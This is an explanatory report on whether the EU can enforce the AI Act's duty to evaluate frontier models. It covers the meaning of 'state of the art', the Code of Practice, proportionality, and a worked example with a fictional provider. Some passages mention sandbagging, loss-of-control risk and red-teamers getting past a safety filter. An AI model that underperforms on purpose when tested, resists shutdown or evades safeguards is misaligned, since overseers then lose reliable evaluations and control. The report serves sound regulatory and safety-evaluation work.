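# Can the EU enforce its duty to evaluate the most advanced AI models?

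## What does the AI Act require of the most advanced models?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it regulates AI systems, meaning finished products and services, according to what people use them for. It bans some uses and classes others as high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people for credit.

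A separate chapter of the Act deals with the models underneath such products. One large language model can write code, answer medical questions and sort CVs, so a law that regulated only uses would not cover the model they share. The chapter therefore places duties on the company that develops the model, whatever the model is used for. The heaviest duties apply to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category largely unrelated to high-risk systems. A simple CV-sorting program can be high-risk, while the developer of a frontier model has the systemic-risk duties even if no employer uses the model for hiring.

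One of those duties is to evaluate the model. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, to find out whether a new model could help a criminal break into company networks, testers might build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model ordinary hacking tools, run it fifty times and count how often it gets in. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such work, the testers can also do adversarial testing, in which they play a hostile user and try to get past the refusal.

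### Models, providers and the AI Office

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

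The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of training examples in one figure. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a smaller model with unusually wide abilities can fall within it. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

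The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. This definition applies wherever the provider is based, and a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Offering a model through an online interface or as a download counts as placing it on the market. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute.

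The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle much of the enforcement for high-risk systems.

### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. It is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission expects this threshold to change as models improve.

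Under Article 51, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. For most providers, classification depends on training compute, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

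A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. In the notification, the provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that figure.

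Even before any duty to evaluate applies, Article 51 calls for judging a model's high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. A recital to the Act, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of these provisions, asks that thresholds and benchmarks be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission can add benchmarks to the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It had not done so when it wrote its guidelines in July 2025, and compute remained the only general trigger for notification.

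A provider can dispute the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the compute, does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects the provider's case to include actual or forecast benchmark results. A weak test helps the provider, because a benchmark run that fails to draw out a model's full ability produces a low score, which supports taking the model out of the regime. The Commission has some protection against this, since the burden of proof lies with the provider and the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It strongly advises providers to send details of the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The duties still apply while a provider disputes the classification. A provider also cannot avoid them by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses systemic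 risks and needs continuous assessment.

A model may also raise serious concerns without being "general-purpose". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a model for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they acknowledge that this assessment is subjective. But ESM3 does not generate human language, so it falls outside the Commission's rule of thumb. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, but this is little help if the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose.

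The gap is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests. The Commission's guidelines allow a model that fails the rule of thumb to count "exceptionally" as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues also say the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. But the announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, gives just over 10^24 for the version with 98 billion parameters, the largest that the developer, EvolutionaryScale, lists. The figure therefore does not establish that the downloadable version passes even 10^23. The paper proposes, as the easiest short-term remedy, that the Commission read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines.

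### How many providers this covers

The best available figure for how many providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties is a planning assumption of "only about 5-15 providers". It comes from the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers may use to demonstrate compliance. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. As examples of the models they had in mind in July 2025, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

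The chairs also doubted that the assumption would hold. Training runs keep growing, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to use its existing tools to update the threshold, give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds tied to capability. The amended Act still sets the threshold at 10^25. If the Commission leaves it there, a chapter drafted for perhaps a dozen developers could apply to many smaller ones, and the AI Office would have far more evaluations to read. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

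### The four duties

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of these models, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provision in full.

Point (a) sets out the evaluation duty. A provider must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also carry out adversarial testing and keep a record of it, and the purpose of all this work is to find and reduce systemic risks. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" has its own legal history.

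The other three are broader:

- Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Point (c) requires it to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

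Points (a) and (b) are linked in practice, because the provider has to judge what the evidence from its evaluations means for people in the EU and then act on it. A provider that runs respectable tests could still fail under point (b) if it draws the wrong conclusion from them. Poor tests could also put it in breach of point (a), even if its conclusion is sensible.

The European Commission applies these duties across the model's whole lifecycle, before and after release. In its view, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first phase that gives a model its general abilities. It treats anything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release from the scope of the Act. A provider might cite that clause if the AI Office asked about tests on an unreleased model. The Commission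 could respond by citing a recital under which providers are expected to take measures along the entire lifecycle, and only the Court of Justice could settle the point.

### When the duties apply

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to enforce them. During that time it offered to work informally with providers, and it promised to treat companies that had signed the Code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026.

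Article 111(3) extends the compliance deadline to 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. This group includes all three models that the Code's chairs named as examples, which they described in July 2025 as already on the EU market. The extension may also cover some later versions, because the Commission interprets "model" broadly. If a later version built on the same pre-training run is legally the same model, it would seem to have the same 2027 deadline.

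In the summer of 2026 the EU changed several of the Act's dates through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The main rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as the law firm Osborne Clarke shows in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models keeps its starting date of 2 August 2025, and the wording of Article 55 is unchanged.

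The legislators amended the Act because technical standards and national oversight bodies for high-risk systems were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text that Parliament adopted in June. Providers of the most advanced models received no extra time, although their evaluation duty also refers to "standardised protocols and tools".

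## What does "state of the art" mean as a legal standard?

The evaluation duty requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act defines neither "standardised" nor "state of the art". The two requirements also conflict. A standardised method has to be fixed and written down so that another team can repeat the test and compare results, while a method that reflects the state of the art has to change whenever researchers find a better one.

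"Standardised" more plausibly means following a documented, repeatable procedure, whoever wrote it, than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Article 55(2), in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lets providers show compliance by other means "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators expected providers to evaluate models before any such standard existed.

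Elsewhere in the same chapter, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the classification thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated text of July 2026. There the phrase means how far the models have advanced. In Article 55 it concerns testing, and calls for comparing a provider's methods with the best available methods, not its model with rival models.

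### When the two demands conflict

A provider may have no test that is both standardised and state of the art. Suppose it has run the same 200 hacking exercises on each of its last four models. The test is standardised, in that the procedure is stable and the results are comparable. But the newest model solves nearly all of the exercises, so the test can no longer show how much more the model could do and is no longer state of the art. Meanwhile, a research group has built a harder test, in which the model attacks a whole simulated company network over several days. This test is state of the art but not standardised, because only that group has run it and nobody has reproduced its results.

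The conflict is worse for adversarial testing, which Article 55 expressly mentions. Once a list of attack prompts becomes standard, a developer can train its model to refuse them, and the test then reveals little about how the model would respond to an attacker who invents new ones.

A lawyer could reconcile the two demands by reading the protocol as a fixed procedure whose tasks, software and attack techniques can change with research. The protocol would set how testers choose tasks, how many attempts they allow, and how they record results and report uncertainty. This reading is grammatically possible because "reflecting the state of the art" can modify "tools" alone.

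The clause can also be read in light of its purpose. Providers must test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and a familiar test that can no longer detect a risk does not serve that aim. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly accept that its terms should be read in light of their purpose, partly because AI develops so fast. In the hacking example, it would be prudent to run both tests for a model generation or two, the old one for comparison and the new one for information. Running both costs more, so the provider may ask how much testing it can be legally required to do.

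### Why legislators use moving standards

A law that listed approved tests would go out of date faster than a parliament could amend it. EU product law has long dealt with this problem by dividing the work between legislators and industry experts. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes how legislators deliberately kept the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems abstract and left industry experts to fill in the details through voluntary technical standards. A legal standard such as "state of the art" also helps keep the law current, without waiting for those experts, because it refers directly to whatever the field can currently do.

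The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers a precedent. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security, "taking into account the state of the art". An encryption method that was adequate in 2018 can become inadequate after researchers break it, without any change to the law. But Article 32 also requires organisations to consider the cost of implementation, the kind of data processing and the level of risk. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act does not mention cost, so on its wording it is stricter.

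German law grades such standards more finely. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague a basis for licensing a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In its decision the court distinguished three levels:

| Standard | What it demands | What an authority has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that practitioners accept and have proved in use | The prevailing opinion among practitioners |
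| State of technology (*Stand der Technik*) | Methods at the front of technical development, even if most practitioners have not adopted them | What is technically necessary and suitable, even where engineers disagree |
| State of science and technology | Precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, even if engineers cannot yet build them | Where the scientific debate stands |

The Atomic Energy Act used the strictest of these standards. If nobody could yet build a precaution that science called for, the authority had to refuse the licence. The court upheld the law despite its vagueness, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and the protection of the public.

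The German version of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, the middle level. This does not settle what the provision means, because all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic and the Court of Justice gives its terms a European meaning independent of national law. Comparing the German levels still helps show what is at stake. A stricter standard protects the public better but forces the authority to take sides in disputes among experts, while a looser one only requires it to find out what most companies do.

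### How the Code defines the phrase

The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code's glossary does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the glossary's definition: "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a policy memo from the think tank The Future Society, says that best practice depends on what providers accept. If every leading developer used the same weak test for biological risk, that test could count as best practice and still fall short of the state of the art. A provider therefore cannot defend its evaluations merely by showing that its competitors use the same ones.

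METR took most of its template from the Code but says it does not believe the template is state of the art. A provider could likewise address every heading in the Code and still use methods that are not state of the art.

The Code also contains an exception that Article 55 lacks. Under its first recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. This is sensible because there is little point in running an elaborate cyberattack simulation on a model that cannot write working code. But a voluntary code cannot amend the Act, so a signatory that uses the exception is relying on an interpretation of the Act, although the principle of proportionality supports that interpretation well.

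### Who decides where the line lies

Providers are the first to decide what counts as "state of the art", because they choose the tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that this wide discretion, together with industry's part in writing standards, could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human oversight.

Researchers have the strongest claim to know where the forefront is, but the Act gives them no formal way to settle the question. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in their full memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, that neither the Act nor the Code says how to identify a state-of-the-art measure, how to resolve competing claims or when to update expectations. They propose that anyone, including a provider, an academic or a civil society group, should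 be able to advance the state of the art if their evidence withstands outside scrutiny, such as peer review or independent reproduction.

Under their proposal, a method would have to be available, proportionate and verifiable. Available means that providers can use it, which excludes the purely aspirational demands that German nuclear law allowed. Proportionate means that its safety benefits justify its burden. Verifiable means that outsiders can check the claims made for it. The AI Office would collect evidence through secure channels, ask the scientific panel about contested claims and keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures.

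The register is the most practical part of the plan, because a provider could look up what the regulator expects before it tests a model. But providers might treat its entries as the most they have to do, and a method that must first be peer reviewed and reproduced could be listed too late for the models it was meant to test. The verifiability criterion is hard to meet for tests of biological or cyber risk, where publishing the details could help an attacker. The memo proposes accepting partial disclosure in such cases, but this narrows the group of experts who can check the tests.

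In practice, the Commission's AI Office decides what counts as state of the art, and EU courts give the Commission some discretion in such decisions. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) cites a 1991 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs "a power of appraisal" for complex technical evaluations. The dispute concerned import duty on an electron microscope for the Technical University of Munich.

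The Commission nevertheless lost that case. The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid, in part because the experts consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge. It also held that the Commission had to examine the facts carefully, hear the party concerned and give adequate reasons. The judgment thus supports the AI Office if it can explain, with competent advice, why a provider's method was behind the state of the art, but not if it merely asserts this.

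The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Until it rules on what "state of the art" means, several readings remain open. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the EU's general-purpose AI rules, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

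### Three routes to compliance

Under Article 55(2), providers can show that they have met the duty through a code of practice, a harmonised standard or "alternative adequate means".

The Code became usable on 1 August 2025, when the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that it was adequate. Twenty-six companies signed at first, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to evaluations. Signing makes the duty more concrete, but the meaning of "state of the art" remains uncertain because the Code itself calls for "at least state-of-the-art" techniques at several points.

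A harmonised standard would give more legal protection, but only "to the extent" that it covers the duty. A standard on cyber testing, for example, would not help a provider whose biological testing was poor. Providers may rely on the Code "until" a harmonised standard is published, so on a literal reading even a narrow standard would end reliance on the whole Code. A more sensible reading is that the standard replaces the Code only on the points it covers.

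Providers that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Meta took this route when it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore likely to be a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, although they can still argue that a different method works equally well.

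### Does signing the Code create a presumption of conformity?

Commentators often say that adhering to the Code gives signatories a "presumption of conformity". CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a strong incentive to sign, and takes it to mean that regulators will assume a signatory complies if it adheres to the Code. The law firm Bird & Bird uses the same term in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

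Article 55(2) does not support them. It attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards and says only that providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's text of the Code also states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, correctly reports in *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models* that the Commission offers the Code as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance but without a presumption of conformity.

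The difference would matter in a dispute. If a provider had followed a harmonised procedure for testing biological risk, the AI Office would have to presume that the provider had complied unless it could produce evidence to the contrary. If the same procedure appeared only in the Code, following it would be good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could weigh that evidence against everything else it knew about the tests.

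In everyday supervision, the generous reading is nearly right. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments. It must also take those commitments into account when it uses its enforcement powers, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes, and they can reduce a fine. But the Commission can revise this policy of trust, whereas a presumption of conformity is a legal right that a provider could invoke in court.

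### How much testing can the AI Office demand?

Article 55(1)(a) does not mention cost, but cost is still relevant under proportionality, a general principle of EU law that limits what public authorities may require. An EU measure must suit its aim, be necessary to achieve it, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* makes a related connection between the Act's references to the state of the art and the idea that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

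Mougan and colleagues apply the three tests to model evaluations. Their paper grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened, and nine of its 22 authors list the AI Office as an affiliation. They write in a personal capacity, so the paper is not Commission policy, but it gives a good idea of how people inside the regulator approach the question.

A suitable evaluation, in their account, has to provide enough information about the risk. They suggest four things to look for:

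- It is realistic, so a cyber test includes the incomplete information and messy systems that an attacker would face.
- It is sensitive enough to register changes in ability, which rules out tests that models already ace or that no model can begin.
- It is specific to a particular risk, for example by testing a step in a plausible attack.
- It is rigorous, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure and gives reliable results.

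An evaluation is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the money, staff and computing power needed to build and run the test, and its intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Balancing then depends on how risky the model appears and how large the provider is. The authors would also consider whether a provider caused its own constraints. A company that scheduled its launch so that testers had only a week would have a weak complaint about lack of time.

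Their worked example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model the sections of code where the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts but requires testers to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws of more kinds, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could ask for HonestCyberEval first and require one of the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

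This staged approach would most help providers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP but lag well behind the frontier, the group that the Code's chairs expected to grow. It would help the AI Office less in close cases. Mougan and colleagues judge from the tests' designs that each offers something the others cannot provide as cheaply, but they do not measure how much information each test yields or what it costs. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a settled method for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective, or for weighing information against burden. If a provider objected that CyberGym was excessive for its model, the AI Office would have to rely on reasoned judgment, without a calculation to support it.

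The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, favours more testing when the evidence is uncertain. The authors give considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. A low score on a test that takes few resources can justify stopping only if the testers have good reason to think that the model could not do the task, rather than that they failed to elicit the ability.

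## What does the Code of Practice ask of an evaluation?

The Code of Practice expands the one-sentence evaluation duty into a procedure. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory identifies the risks a model might pose, tests for them, compares the results with thresholds it has set itself, decides whether to release the model and sends the evidence to the AI Office. The chapter is fairly demanding about how carefully a provider tests, but much less specific about which tests to run and what result should stop a release.

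### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists the nine independent experts who drafted it. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake each chaired a working group with two vice-chairs. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Samwald is a professor in Austria who works on evaluations, one vice-chair co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute, and another joined it very early.

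The AI Office selected the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Hundreds of people from industry, academia and civil society took part, and the drafters had gone through three rounds of feedback by March 2025. The companies that would have to follow the text also commented on it. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

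In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Initially, 26 had signed, and the page does not explain the difference. Some signatories may not have a model the chapter covers, because the Commission also lets providers without systemic-risk models sign it.

xAI, which signed only this chapter, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It has the same commitments on evaluation as OpenAI or Google, but must find other ways to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta is still absent from the Commission's list. It had refused to sign on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. No Chinese company was on the list at the launch, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek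 had joined it by September 2026.

### The plan comes before the tests

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess and control systemic risks across all its models. In it, the signatory states which results would make a risk unacceptable, which safeguards it would add as its models become more capable, and when it expects to have a model that crosses the next threshold.

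In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office should therefore know the thresholds about a week before the release, at the latest. A provider can change them afterwards, but it has to record how and why in a changelog.

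During development, the provider runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses, for example each time training compute doubles or the model gains a new tool. These evaluations do not have to meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3 of the chapter. The full process must meet them, and the provider runs it before release and again if the risk changes materially.

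The example of a fictional provider, Halden, shows how the full process works. Halden is about to release a new model that writes and runs code. All figures in the example are invented.

### Choosing the risks and writing scenarios

Four risks are compulsory, whatever the provider thinks of their likelihood:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
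- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure, privacy and democratic processes. The provider itself decides which of these risks are systemic for its own model, so if it leaves out a risk to privacy, it does not have to evaluate the model for that risk.

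For each risk it identifies, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. Halden must cover cyber offence and writes two scenarios for it. In one, three criminals with moderate skills use the model to break into a hospital network and encrypt patient records. In the other, an experienced group uses it to find unknown flaws in widely used software. Halden considers a third, an attack on an electricity grid, but drops it because it thinks the model's knowledge of industrial equipment is too limited.

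Because of the scenarios it chose, Halden will build a test with office computers and a patient database, and will learn little about how the model handles the controls of a power station. Before designing the test, it also has to gather information that does not depend on the model, for example from incident databases or expert interviews. Halden interviews two security consultants, who say that criminals often lose days working out which machines on a network are worth attacking, so it decides to include that task in the test.

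### What Measure 3.2 requires

Measure 3.2, the Code's central provision on evaluation, commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk. Signatories must examine the model's capabilities, tendencies, effects and affordances (the tools, computing power and other resources available to it).

The provider chooses the methods, as long as they suit the model and the risk. The Code's examples include sets of questions, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. A fixed set of questions, however good, would therefore not be enough on its own to meet Measure 3.2.

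Halden picks two methods for its hospital scenario. It builds a practice network of 30 computers, with a patient database on one of them, and counts how often the model reaches the database. It also gives four security specialists a week to use the model however they like and write down anything that surprises them. Both methods are reasonable, and the Code would also have allowed others.

### Rigour

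Appendix 3 sets the quality requirements, beginning with scientific and technical rigour, which the Code divides into three parts.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. A provider can show this by using a large enough sample, repeating the test under different conditions, keeping the test material out of the model's training data and reading what the model did. Halden plans 50 attempts. If the model succeeds in 11 of them, the success rate is 22%, but with so few attempts a 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 35%. More attempts would narrow the range but cost more. The Code sets no minimum number, so Halden decides how many are enough.

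External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. Halden's practice network has no security staff watching for intruders, but a real hospital's network might. A provider can deal with such differences by documenting them and testing in varied environments.

Reproducibility means that another team could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Publishing all the materials from a test of hacking ability might help attackers, but the Code also accepts releasing them securely to the AI Office as a way to show reproducibility.

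### Elicitation

Signatories must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability. They may give the model more computing time, better tools or improved prompts, or train it further for the task. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised the test.

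The Code adds two minimum conditions. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, and they must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in normal use. Because the first condition depends on the scenario, a provider that considers only unskilled attackers sets itself a low minimum, although the general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation still applies.

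Halden first gives its model a command line and a simple program that lets it act, see the result and act again. The model reaches the patient database in 3 of 50 attempts. An engineer reads the records of the failed attempts and notices that the model keeps searching machines it has already searched. Halden gives the model a file for notes and twice as much computing time, and it then succeeds in 11 of 50 attempts. Further work might raise the figure again, but Halden stops here, and the Code has no rule for deciding whether this is too early.

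### Testing the safeguards

If a provider relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it has to test them too, including against attempts to defeat them. Someone might jailbreak the model by using prompts that get around its refusals, or retrain it to remove the refusals. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. The provider also has to consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguard and how likely it is to weaken.

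Halden plans to use a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins. Eight testers spend ten days trying to get past it and find two ways that work. Halden blocks both. Testers find no others in a second ten-day round, and Halden ends the testing. Again, Halden itself chooses when to stop, and testers might have found another way past the filter in a third round.

### Qualified teams, time and computing power

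Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. For cyber offence, that means people who can run a model properly and people who know how attackers break into computer systems. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, and having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method.

The provider must give the team adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, often called "helpful-only". Halden's team uses such a version for the network test because a refusal could otherwise look like an inability to hack.

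The team also needs enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can find software bugs that lower the score. The Code is unusually specific about time and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A provider could therefore defend a shorter period for a simple test, but a team that had four days for a new and complicated one would have good grounds to object.

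### Independent external evaluators

A signatory must normally have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and good information security. To count as independent, they must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. They are entitled to the same kind of access, time and resources as the internal team, and the signatory may not store or analyse their test runs without express permission.

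The provider chooses the evaluator but has to explain the choice. The definition of independence leaves open how much paid work an evaluator can do for a provider before it becomes financially dependent. The AI Office discussed such questions with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office plans a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants broadly welcomed the plan but suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

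Halden appoints an outside company, which has 20 business days to do its evaluation. The company builds its own tools for the model, and with them the model reaches the patient database in 16 of 50 attempts, or 32%. That is ten percentage points higher than Halden got with the same model on the same network.

External testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

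### Comparing the results with the provider's own tiers

Evaluation results alone do not show whether a risk is acceptable. The provider first works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", which is one of the Code's own examples.

The provider then compares its findings with its risk tiers, the thresholds it set in the Framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. But the provider decides where to set each tier, and must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

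It must also add a safety margin to allow for things such as poor elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure.

Halden's Framework sets the threshold for the third cyber tier at a 30% success rate on the practice network. Halden applies a margin of five percentage points, so it treats the tier as reached at 25%. Its own result of 22% is below that level, and the external evaluator's 32% is above it. Halden accepts the higher figure, so it must have the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier, which are the filter and identity checks for customers who want to do security work.

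### Deciding whether to release

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and then reassess the risks. This rule covers the provider's own use of the model as well as its sale.

Halden adds the filter and the identity checks, tests the filter as described above and repeats the assessment. It concludes that the hospital scenario is now "unlikely" and that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also decides not to offer the model as a download, because anyone who downloaded it could remove the filter. Another company might look at the same evidence and decide to wait, and the Code contains no number that could be used to determine which of them was right.

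### What the AI Office receives

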